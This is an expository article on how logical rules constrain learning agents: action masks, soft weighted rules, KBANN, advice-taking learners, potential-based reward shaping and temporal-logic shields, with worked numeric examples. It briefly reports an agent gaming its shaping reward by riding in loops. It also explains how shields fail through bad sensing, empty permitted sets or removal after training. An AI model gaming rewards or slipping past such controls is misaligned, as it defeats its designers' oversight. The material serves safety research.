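# How hand-written logical rules control learning agents, and what they keep the agents from learning

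## How a rule and a learned probability are combined

A learning agent is a computer program that observes a situation, chooses an action and adjusts its later choices based on the results. Learning agents play games, steer robots and cars, schedule factory machines and, as language models, write text and operate other software. They learn by estimating probabilities from data. The people who deploy them often know things that are missing from the data, or want limits that hold regardless of the data, so they write logical rules such as "never step onto lava" or "never drive through a red light". Researchers have combined such rules with learned probabilities since the neural networks of the 1990s, and engineers now do the same with language models that call tools. There are only a few ways to combine the two, and the choice determines whether experience can ever outweigh the rule.

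### The agent and its policy

The standard model of an agent's world is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition probability for each move from one state to another under a given action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The probabilities of all the actions available in a state add up to one.

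In reinforcement learning, an agent searches for a good policy by trial and error. It acts, collects rewards, and raises the probability of actions that led to high rewards. It usually tries to maximize the discounted return, a sum of rewards in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

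In most current agents, a neural network computes the policy. The network usually gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions whose scores are equal, so each has a probability of 0.25. If the agent takes one of them and earns a reward of 1, the learning algorithm raises that action's score in proportion to 0.75 and lowers each of the other scores in proportion to 0.25.

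A learned policy that applies a softmax to finite scores gives every action at least a small probability, however badly that action has turned out. Over enough decisions, the agent will probably take even a bad action. This is one reason people use rules.

### Hard rules

Suppose that a driving agent comes to a red light and that its policy gives "go" 0.7, "slow" 0.2 and "stop" 0.1, perhaps because its rewards favoured short journeys. Its designers add a hard rule: at a red light, never go. The computation deletes "go" and keeps the other two actions, which together hold a probability of 0.3. This sum is the allowed probability, Z. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again, so "slow" becomes 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 and "stop" becomes 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. In general:

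π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / Z if the rule permits a in s, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of π(a|s) over the permitted actions. Probability theory has a name for this operation, conditioning: π′ is the learned policy given that the action is a permitted one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) writes the effect of a conventional shield in this form. A shield is a component that removes or replaces actions that would break a logical safety rule. The simplest kind has the policy draw again whenever it draws a forbidden action. On average that takes 1/Z draws, which is about three at the red light and a hundred where the allowed probability is 0.01. Programmers of neural networks mostly avoid the repeated draws with a mask, which overwrites the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number before the softmax. When Huang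 and Ontañón mask one of their four equal actions, the other three rise from 0.25 to 0.33. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses masks to bring in expert knowledge.

Conditioning on the rule does not change the relative probabilities of the permitted actions. "Slow" is still twice as probable as "stop", because the rule does not favor either one.

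It is also the smallest change that satisfies the rule, if one measures change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a new distribution q and an old one p, this divergence is the average, taken under q, of ln(q/p); with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Here every surviving action has grown by the same factor, 1/Z, so the average is ln(1/Z), or −ln Z. At the red light that makes −ln 0.3 = 1.2 nats. An appendix to *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a work on storing the uncertain output of text-recognition software, proves that no other distribution over the permitted options lies closer to the original. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an identity from which the same result follows in one line. For any q that respects the rule,

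KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π′) − ln Z.

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so π′ is the unique minimum. Other repairs change the policy more. A shield that replaced every "go" with "stop" would leave "slow" at 0.2 and "stop" at 0.8, a move of 1.66 nats, and one that always stopped would move the policy by 2.3 nats. A cautious engineer may still think a larger change is better, because a policy that made "go" the most likely action at a red light may not be reliable in choosing between slowing and stopping.

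The change a hard rule makes to the policy, −ln Z, depends only on Z, the total probability the policy gives to permitted actions. If Z is 0.99, the change is 0.01 nats, and the rule barely affects the policy. If Z is 0.01, the change is 4.6 nats. A hard rule therefore changes the policy most where it contradicts most of what the agent has learned. A large −ln Z can mean that the agent has learned something dangerous or that the rule has stopped a harmless action (a false block), and the value alone does not distinguish the two cases.

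### Soft rules

A soft rule lowers the probability of an action that violates it, but not to zero. It multiplies the probability of each violating action by exp(−w), where w is the weight of the rule, and then renormalises. With w = 2, the factor is 0.135. If "go" violates the rule, its probability falls from 0.7 to 0.095 and the total falls to 0.395. Dividing by that total gives "go" a final probability of 0.24.

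| | go | slow | stop | distance from learned policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| soft rule, w = 2 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| soft rule, w = 5 | 0.015 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| hard rule | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.20 |

As w grows, the soft rule turns into the hard one.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) derived this formula in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* by looking for the distribution that best balances closeness to the network's output, again measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, against a weighted penalty for each violated rule. The formula, with its exponential factor, is the exact solution, and an infinite weight gives a hard rule. Their rules can also be partly true. For example, one rule for classifying sentences as positive or negative says that a sentence of the form "A but B" should take the sentiment of B. If the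 network gives clause B a 0.9 probability of being positive, the rule has a truth value of 0.95 when the whole sentence is labelled "positive" and 0.55 when it is labelled "negative". The penalty is the rule's weight times the amount by which its truth value falls short of 1. With a weight of 2, a sentence that the network had rated equally likely to be positive or negative gets a 0.69 probability of being positive.

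*Markov Logic Networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) attaches weights to formulas of first-order logic and interprets each weight as the log odds between a world where the formula holds and one where it fails, other things being equal. It also proves that as all the weights grow equally towards infinity, the probability of every world that violates a consistent set of formulas falls to zero, which recovers ordinary logic. For the driving agent, a rule of weight w subtracts w from the log odds of going. With a weight of 2, "go" is still more likely than not if the learned policy gives it a probability above 0.88. If further training raised that probability to 0.99, the weighted rule would reduce it only to 0.93, while the hard rule would still reduce it to zero.

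Because data can override a soft rule, the rule cannot guarantee that the agent obeys it, even when its weight is large. At w = 10, the agent in the example has about a one in ten thousand chance of driving through a given red light. Over ten thousand independent red lights, the chance that it does so at least once is about 65 per cent.

### Why certainty cannot be unlearned

Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how a large weight differs from an infinite one. The odds that a belief is true after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the belief is true than if it is false.

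If an agent believes with probability 0.99 that going at this light is harmful, the odds are 99 to 1. If each observation then counts two to one against the belief, seven observations bring its probability below one half, and ten divide the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaving a probability of about 0.09. Even a belief held at 0.999999 falls below one half after twenty. But no number of observations can change a belief held at 1, because the alternative starts with probability zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

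An agent under a hard rule behaves as if it were certain of the rule and ruled out any violation, although an action's probability in a policy is not itself a belief. No data can raise the forbidden action's probability above zero. Masking also affects learning. In Huang and Ontañón's example, the adjustment to the masked action's score is zero, while the scores of the permitted actions change by 0.67 and −0.33. In a network whose actions share weights, the masked action's score may still change, but never because of the results of taking that action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) concludes that, in scheduling factory machines, training lowers the score of a permitted action that turns out badly but leaves the forbidden action's score unchanged. Because the agent never takes the forbidden action, it also never collects observations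 that could count against the rule.

A designer may still want a hard rule, one that evidence cannot change, for an action that could kill someone the first time the agent takes it. Any correction then has to come from a person who rewrites the rule.

### When two rules disagree

Suppose the driving agent also has a rule that it must go when an ambulance comes up behind it, to clear the lane. At a red light with an ambulance behind, the red-light rule sets "go" to 0 and the ambulance rule sets it to 1. Applied together as hard rules, they leave no action, so Z is zero and the division fails. Classical logic has a similar problem because every formula follows from a contradiction. Richardson and Domingos remark that this makes painstaking knowledge engineering a necessity.

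Wolf and Musolesi (2023), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, met the problem in an agent assembled from several modules: hand-written rules, a database of past runs, a skill learned earlier on another task, and a component that goes on learning. The agent moves through small grid worlds under six rules. Four send it towards a key, a ball, a door or a goal, and two forbid a step forward when lava or a wall is directly ahead. Each rule that applies proposes a probability for each action, and where the proposals conflict the rule module takes their average. (Wolf and Musolesi call this a simple solution to a matter outside their main focus.)

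If one rule gives an action a probability of 1 and another gives it 0, averaging them yields 0.5, so neither rule's guarantee holds. Suppose the goal lies straight ahead, beyond the lava. The goal rule gives "forward" a probability of 1 and the lava rule gives it 0, so the module recommends the fatal step half the time. More rules can make this worse. If a key, a ball, a door and a goal are all on the far side, four rules give "forward" a 1 and only the lava rule gives it a 0, which raises the average to 0.8.

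The selector, itself a trained network, also weakens the rule, because it weights the modules and adds up their recommendations. If the rule module has weight 0.4 and gives "forward" a probability of zero, while the other modules give it 0.5 on average, the agent still steps forward with probability 0.3. So a rule that assigns zero inside a module works as a soft rule on the agent as a whole. Even so, in a grid with one stream of lava, the combined agent reached a mean reward of 0.90, against 0.62 for the same learning algorithm without added knowledge, and took the fewest unsafe actions during training of all the agents compared.

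Wolf and Musolesi propose a priority order for cases where achieving the fewest violations is not good enough. Instead of contributing a recommendation to the average, the rules supply a mask that is 0 for each unsafe action and 1 for every other action. The finished policy is multiplied by this mask, then divided by the total probability of the allowed actions. The mask has to come from the prohibitions themselves, before any averaging, because averaging can raise a forbidden action's probability to 0.5, which no longer marks it as forbidden.

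The same principle settles a conflict between two rules. The higher rule removes the actions it forbids, and the lower rule applies only to those left. If the red-light rule outranks the ambulance rule, the agent never drives through a red light, and the ambulance rule guarantees only that the agent clears the lane whenever the light is not red. Someone has to rank the rules by judging which would be worse to break.

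Another way to handle conflicting rules is to weight them, as Richardson and Domingos recommend for merging bodies of knowledge that partly contradict each other. If a rule against going has weight 2 and a rule for going has weight 3, the net weight is 1 in favour, and the probability of "go" rises from 0.7 to 0.86. Two opposed rules of equal weight cancel exactly, however large the weight, and the agent acts as if it had neither. Weighting always yields a usable answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow either rule.

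### What a guarantee rests on

A hard rule is meant to ensure that the agent never takes a forbidden action. The arithmetic achieves this only if the rule's wording matches what its author meant, the facts it takes as input are true, a permitted action always exists, and every action must pass the rule before the agent takes it.

Of the conditions a rule must meet, mathematics helps least with its wording. Wolf and Musolesi claim that a priority mask brings unsafe actions down to zero, provided the rules cover all cases. Their lava rule covers only the square directly ahead. That is enough for an agent that can enter no other square, but it would fail if the agent could step sideways or the lava could spread. Rule writers also state what is usually true as if it always were. Richardson and Domingos asked four members of a university department to describe it in logical formulas and got 96.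 One was that each student has at most one adviser, which is usually but not always true. This formula is informative as a soft rule, but as a hard rule it is wrong about every student with more than one adviser.

Whether a rule's inputs are true depends on the sensors and models that supply them. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes a shield's decisions as safe within the assumed model, and Yang and colleagues observe that work on shielding often assumes perfect sensors. If the car's camera misses two red lights in a hundred, the rule is not triggered at those two, and "go" keeps its learned probability of 0.7. The car then drives through an average of 1.4 red lights in a hundred, although the rule allows none. Some shields allow for perception errors, but their guarantees still depend on assumptions about those errors. The guarantee in *Interval POMDP Shielding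 for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) holds if the true pattern of errors is among those the designers allowed for.

*Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on obstacle avoidance, notes that masking suppresses forbidden actions only if at least one valid action remains. When none remains, the outcome depends on how the mask changes the scores. If it replaces every score with the same large negative number, all scores are equal, and the car goes, slows or stops with probability one third each. If it adds that number to every score, the softmax cancels it, because only differences between scores count, and in exact arithmetic the learned policy is unchanged, with "go" at 0.7. In both versions the rule fails without an error message.

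A milder form of the problem arises when the rule permits an action but the policy gives it a probability of exactly zero, as estimates from plain counts often do. *Artificial Rosetta Stone* (2026), on the reconstruction of note sequences in Indian ragas, points out that renormalising cannot bring such an action back. Statistical smoothing has to give unseen actions a small probability beforehand, as a step separate from the rule. A rule can also apply too late for the agent to comply. For example, a car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour cannot stop for a light that turns red ten metres ahead. Shields computed from temporal logic therefore look ahead and block actions that would lead to states where the agent cannot comply.

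The fourth condition concerns the system around the rule. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a shield as sound if every policy that complies with it meets the safety requirement. This covers even untrained policies, but not policies that can bypass the shield. A designer also can't assume that an agent trained under a rule will follow it once it is no longer enforced. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, using a mask that blocked most invalid commands, and then tested them without the mask. With the mask, the agents had collected the full reward of 40 on maps of every size. Without it, the average return fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents tried to command a nonexistent unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

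## Rules given as advice that experience can overrule

A hard rule stays in force until a person rewrites it. In the 1990s, several researchers instead used hand-written rules as a starting point for learning, which the data could then change. Such a rule works as advice that helps most when examples are scarce and has less influence as they accumulate.

### Turning a rule into a network

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, described KBANN, a method that builds if-then rules into a neural network before training. Each unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and subtracts a threshold to get a total, x. It then applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), to get an activation between 0 and 1. An activation near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false".

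KBANN converts a rule by creating one unit for its conclusion. Each condition that must hold gets a link of weight ω, and each condition that must not hold gets a link of weight −ω. If P conditions must hold, the unit's threshold is (P − ½)ω. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, which they found worked well in practice.

In the rule "brake if the light is red and the car is moving, unless a police officer is waving it on", the two conditions that must hold each get a weight of 4, and the exception gets −4. With two required conditions, the threshold is 1.5 × 4 = 6.

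| red light | moving | officer waving | weighted sum | sum minus threshold | activation of "brake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| yes | no | no | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| no | no | no | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

The unit is active only when the rule applies. A larger ω would push the activations closer to 0 and 1. With ω = 10, the activation in the first row would be 0.993.

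When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own unit, and another unit with a threshold of ω/2 becomes active if any of them is active. The rules need separate units because a shared unit could become active when neither rule is satisfied. For example, if one rule has three conditions and another has four, a threshold low enough for the first rule's three conditions would also let any other three of the seven activate the shared unit.

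KBANN then adds inputs that the rules leave out but an expert thinks may matter. It also adds links of weight zero between neighbouring layers, so that training can discover connections the rule writer missed, and it adds a tiny random number to every weight. Ordinary backpropagation then trains the network by comparing its answers with the correct ones and shifting every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If drivers in the examples braked at red lights even when an officer waved them on, training could remove the exception from the rule by moving the third weight from −4 to 0.

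Towell and Shavlik encountered a problem similar to the one that certainty poses for Bayes' theorem. A network built from rules starts out confident, whether or not the rules are right. Under the usual squared error, the correction to an output unit with activation a contains the factor a(1 − a). At a = 0.99 that factor is about 0.01, so a confidently wrong unit hardly changes. They switched to cross-entropy, an error measure that removes this factor, so a confident mistake produces a large correction.

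They also described an optional penalty for moving weights away from their starting values, but did not use it in their reported experiments. The penalty on each weight levels off as the weight moves further, so enough data could still outweigh it. They made rules permanent only in a second network, where they froze the units that stood for definitions because there is no reason to revise what a symbol means during training.

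### The promoter test

The best-known test of KBANN involved promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes and to which the protein RNA polymerase binds. The task was to decide whether a sequence of 57 DNA letters contained a promoter, and half of the 106 sequences in the data set did. Michiel Noordewier took the rules from the biological literature. The rules required a promoter to have a suitable conformation and two contact regions, and they listed letter patterns for each.

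The rules were useless as a classifier. They were so strict that they recognised none of the 53 promoters, and they classified exactly half of the sequences correctly. But they identified the relevant positions in the sequence and useful combinations of letters.

The catalogue entry for the data, *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1987), lists results from a test published in 1990. Each method trained on 105 of the 106 sequences and classified the remaining one, with each sequence left out in turn.

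| method | errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| neural network without rules | 8 |
| a biologist's hand-made filters | 12 |
| nearest neighbour | 13 |
| decision tree (ID3) | 19 |

A difference of four sequences is small, but in their longer study Towell and Shavlik repeated the comparison with eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of starting weights, and found KBANN's advantage statistically significant. The advantage therefore did not depend on a lucky ordering or set of weights, though it might not hold for other promoters, since every run used the same 106 sequences.

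The rules help more when the network has little training data. Towell and Shavlik set aside 26 sequences for testing and trained on growing subsets of the other 80. With the smallest subsets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the network without rules, and with all 80 sequences it was about four points lower. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the network without rules needed more than 50.

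Two further experiments tested where KBANN's advantage came from. A network with KBANN's layout but random weights did worse than KBANN and no better than an ordinary network. An ordinary network that started with links only to the DNA positions named in the rules, plus a few random links, did better than a fully connected one but worse than KBANN. The rules therefore helped both by picking out relevant inputs and by supplying useful combinations of them.

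### When the rules are wrong or the data plentiful

A second DNA task suggests that advice can also make a network less accurate. The task was to recognize splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of the copy of a gene. The data set contained 3,190 examples, and the 23 rules classified 61 per cent of them correctly, mostly by labelling them as neither of the two kinds of junction. With few training examples, KBANN again led the network without rules by about 20 points, but with the largest training set it fell about two points behind.

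Towell and Shavlik offered two explanations. One is that the rules for splice junctions were sparse and gave the network little to build on. The other is that the rules kept the network from reaching a solution very different from the one they described, which would show only once there was enough data to find a better one. The learning curve fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first, and two points is a small gap. With 900 examples, KBANN did slightly better or slightly worse depending on how the errors were counted.

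The promoter rules were deliberately damaged to test how well training repairs bad advice. Reversing conditions, so that a rule required what it should have excluded, did the most harm. With about 30 per cent of the conditions reversed, KBANN did worse than a network given no rules. Deleting up to about 10 per cent of the rules was tolerable. Adding irrelevant conditions did little damage, and even with one added for every two original conditions, KBANN did better than the network without rules.

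Adding whole random rules also had almost no effect, but many of these rules probably never applied. They had four conditions on average, and each condition required one particular letter out of four, so a typical rule matched one sequence in 256. The experiment used only 106 sequences. It therefore gives little evidence about the effect of a false rule that applies often.

Experience can overrule a wrong rule without fully undoing its harm. With roughly a hundred examples, a network that started from badly wrong rules performed worse than one that started from random weights.

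### Advice to an agent that is already learning

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) extended KBANN's technique to reinforcement learners, which have to learn by acting instead of being given correct answers as a classifier is. A person watches the agent and occasionally writes a suggestion in a simple programming language with if-then rules and loops. Suggestions can come at any time, including halfway through training.

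The agent is a Q-learner. For each state s and action a, it estimates Q(s,a), the discounted return it can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A neural network computes these estimates, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Advice is added to this network the same way KBANN adds rules to a classifier. For "if the light is red, stop", new units would detect the condition, and a link from them would raise the estimate for "stop". Training then continues, adjusting both the new and old weights.

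The agent played a game on a seven-by-seven grid, according to *Paper Review #5* (Gustafson, 2000), a student's review of an earlier version of the work. Maclin and Shavlik report that good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward, that it helped at any stage of training, and that more advice could bring further gains. Their method also did better than a naive way of using the same advice.

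The design relies on further learning to remove bad advice, as Gustafson notes. How quickly that happens depends on whether the advice rates an action too high or too low. For example, a simplified agent might store each estimate separately and move it a tenth of the way towards the observed result after every try. It has three actions and already has the correct estimate, 0.5, for one of them.

Suppose bad advice raises the estimate for a worthless action to 1. The agent then prefers this action and keeps taking it. After seven tries, the estimate has fallen to 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, which is below the estimate for the alternative, so the agent has unlearned the advice and switches by about its eighth visit to the state.

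Now suppose bad advice lowers the estimate for an excellent action to 0, when its true value is 1. Seven tries would again be enough to correct the estimate, but the low estimate keeps the agent from choosing the action except at random. If the agent picks an action at random on one visit in ten, it tries this one on about one visit in thirty, so the correction takes about 210 visits. If it never explores, it never corrects the estimate. Mistaken warnings therefore tend to last longer than mistaken recommendations, and a soft rule against an action can work almost like a hard one in practice.

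### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers can also give advice through the reward, by giving the agent a small bonus for each step towards a goal. This is called reward shaping. The agent can learn to collect the bonuses without reaching the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward for progress again and again.

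Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to bonuses of the wrong form and identified a form that avoids them. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is high where the rule says it is good to be and low where it says it is bad. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of its normal reward, the bonus

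F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent applies to later rewards. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, so the sum over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer has to give its final state a potential of zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

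The bonus speeds up learning because it arrives early. Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal with reward 1, and γ = 0.9. Without a bonus, the agent receives nothing until it reaches the goal, and a simple Q-learner extends its value estimates back only one square per run. Now let the potential of each square equal the best return obtainable from it: 0.81 at three steps from the goal, 0.9 at two and 1 at one. A step forward from the square three steps away gives a bonus of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. A step back, to a square with potential 0.729, gives 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.15. The agent can therefore tell the right move from the wrong one at once. A designer who knew these values exactly would not need learning, but a rough guess such as distance to the goal can still help.

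Because of the same cancellation, the bonus cannot enforce a rule. Suppose the rule is "keep away from the lava", and squares beside the lava have a potential of −1 while all others have 0. Stepping onto a lava-side square changes the agent's reward by −0.9. Stepping off on the next move adds 1, which is worth 0.9 after one step of discounting, so the two cancel. If a short cut along the lava yields a higher return than the safe route, the best policy still takes the short cut.

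The potentials don't deter the agent from falling in, either. If lava ends the run, its potential has to be zero, so stepping from the edge into the lava earns the same bonus of 1 as stepping back to safety. Only the original reward can separate the two. A designer could break this requirement and give lava a potential of −10, and the agent would then receive a penalty that is never offset. That penalty can change the best policy, which is what the designer wants in this case.

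*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that the only changes to the rewards certain to preserve the best policy, when nothing more is known about the environment, are adding a potential-based bonus and multiplying all rewards by a positive number. A bonus that makes the agent follow a rule against its interests therefore cannot also preserve its original goal in every environment.

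Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a potential-based bonus is in effect a choice of starting values, which makes shaping closely resemble KBANN's use of rules. The paper compares a learner that receives the bonus with one that receives none but starts with each estimate Q(s,a) higher by Φ(s). After a move from s to s′, the second learner's correction contains an extra γΦ(s′) from the estimate for the new state and an extra −Φ(s) from the estimate for the old one, which add up to the bonus. Given the same experience, both learners therefore make the same corrections, and their estimates for any state and action always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect a choice that depends only on how the actions' estimates differ from each other.

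This form also limits which rules a designer can express. "At a red light, stop" favours one action over others in the same state, but a potential assigns a single value to the whole state. The designer has to restate the rule in terms of the states that actions lead to, for instance by giving a low potential to being in the junction while the light is red.

### Whether a trained network keeps the rule

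Shaping is designed to leave the best policy unchanged. In 2016, Hu and colleagues instead wanted a network to learn a rule during training and keep following it afterwards. Their "A but B" rule first adjusts the network's output as a soft rule. The network then trains to match both the correct labels and the adjusted output, which serves as a teacher, in a procedure called distillation. After training, a user can drop the rule and keep only the network.

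Hu and colleagues reported that the distilled network classified sentences more accurately than the same network trained without the rule, by less than two percentage points. Accuracy was higher still when they kept applying the rule to the output.

Gains of that size can come from chance. Two networks with the same design and data end up with different accuracies if they start from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the examples. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) therefore averaged over many more seeds than was usual, and found distillation ineffective. They got a significantly larger improvement, without any explicit rule, by replacing the network's word representations with ones that had been learned beforehand from a large body of text and that take account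 of the surrounding sentence.

The re-test shows that a rule used only during training may have no measurable effect on the trained network. It covered one rule and one kind of task, so it does not rule out distillation in general. The splice-junction network may have retained too much of its advice, while the sentiment network apparently retained too little. In both cases the designer could find out only by testing the trained network, because a rule is hard to locate once it has been absorbed into thousands of weights.

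More recent designs often keep the rule outside the learned weights, as *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking* (2025) does with its masks. Wolf and Musolesi's 2023 modular agent is closer to the advice-takers of the 1990s, because training its selector can reduce the rules' influence. This training doesn't change the rules' wording, so a person can still read, correct or remove them.

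## A shield computed from temporal logic

When a rule stays outside the learned weights, engineers can prove properties of the program that enforces it without analysing the network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such a program, called a shield, from a written rule and a rough model of the agent's environment.

Computing a shield is difficult because it requires looking ahead. By the time a rule applies, the agent may be unable to obey it, so the computation must find every earlier action, even one that looks harmless, that might leave the agent in that position.

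### A rule about time

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know, so the agent has to learn by trial and error when to open the valve. Whatever it learns, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds because frequent switching wears the valve out.

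The three-second limit concerns a sequence of events, while ordinary logic describes a single moment. Linear temporal logic adds operators for later moments: G means "always", X "at the next step", F "eventually" and U "until". With one step per second, the rule for the tank has four parts, and all of them must hold:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

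The third part means that, at every moment, if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it is also closed two and three seconds from now. The fourth part is the same with "open" and "close" exchanged.

These are safety rules in the technical sense that any violation can be detected after a finite time and nothing that happens later can undo it. "The tank will eventually be full" is not a safety rule, because it could still come true no matter how long one has waited. Alshiekh and colleagues compute shields only for safety rules.

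### The rule as a game

A standard procedure turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks what the rule depends on. For the tank, the automaton has six working states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one, two, or at least three seconds. A seventh state, the error state, means the agent has broken the rule.

The second ingredient is the abstraction, a simplified model of how the water level can change. It divides the tank into 100 levels of one litre each. With the valve open, the level stays the same or rises by up to 2 litres in a second. With the valve closed, it stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre. The abstraction omits probabilities and the heater, which keeps it small. It must include every change that can happen in the real tank, though it may also include changes that never happen there.

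Each combination of a valve state and a water level is a position in a game, which makes 6 × 100 = 600 positions. Two more positions represent a broken rule and a change in level that the abstraction excludes, for a total of 602. One player represents the environment and picks the next level from those the abstraction allows. The other picks the valve setting and loses if the rule is ever broken. Treating the environment as an opponent ensures that the shield covers the worst case.

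The computation starts with the position in which the rule is broken and works backwards, adding every position from which the environment can force the game there, whatever the valve does. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The remaining positions are the winning ones, and the shield permits an action only if every level that could follow leaves the game in one of them.

Near the bottom of the tank, this takes three steps. Level 3 means the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres, and less than 1 litre counts as dry.

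1. At level 1, with the valve closed for two seconds, the valve has to stay closed for a third. The level may fall below 1 litre, so the position is lost.
2. At level 2, with the valve closed for one second, the valve also has to stay closed. The level may fall to 1, which leads to the position in step 1, so this position is lost too.
3. At level 3, with the valve open and free to close, closing it may lead to the position in step 2, but leaving it open does not. The position is winning, and the shield forbids "close".

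The shield lets the valve close at level 4, because the water can drop only to level 1 in three seconds, and at that level the shield reopens the valve.

The same reasoning applies near the top. A newly opened valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if water flows in at the maximum 2 litres a second and none flows out. From level 93 the water can reach 99, which is still allowed, but from 94 it can reach 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above level 93. This limit follows from the tank's capacity, the maximum inflow and the three-second minimum, although the written rule doesn't state it. A valve that has already been open for three seconds can close at any time, so it may stay open up to level 97.

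### Offering a list or replacing a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call these a pre-shield and a post-shield. They note that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask of permitted actions, while a post-shield works with any algorithm but may bias what the agent learns.

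The two kinds of shield can produce different policies. A shield that lists the permitted actions keeps their relative probabilities, as in the red-light example. A shield that always substitutes the same action adds all of the rejected action's probability to the substitute, even if the agent rated the substitute lowest.

To avoid such distortions, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action, and selects a different one only if every ranked action is unsafe.

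The designer also has to decide whether an action that the shield rejected receives a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. In either case, the agent has more to learn from if it ranks several actions. If it ranks three and all are unsafe, it can update its estimates for four actions in one step, the three rejected ones and the one the shield carried out.

### Correctness and minimal interference

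The shield's correctness follows from the definition of a winning position. The game starts in a winning position. In every winning position, whatever level the environment picks, at least one valve setting leads to another winning position, and the shield permits only such settings. By induction, the game never leaves the winning positions, and the agent always has a permitted action. This argument does not depend on how the agent chooses, so it holds from the first step of training, when the policy is close to random.

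Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. If it forbids an action, the environment player has some sequence of moves, all allowed by the abstraction, that would break the rule whatever the agent did afterwards. There is a Markov decision process that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and gives every such sequence a probability above zero. In that environment, permitting the action would create a risk that no later action could remove. The shield cannot distinguish that environment from the real one, so it has to forbid the action.

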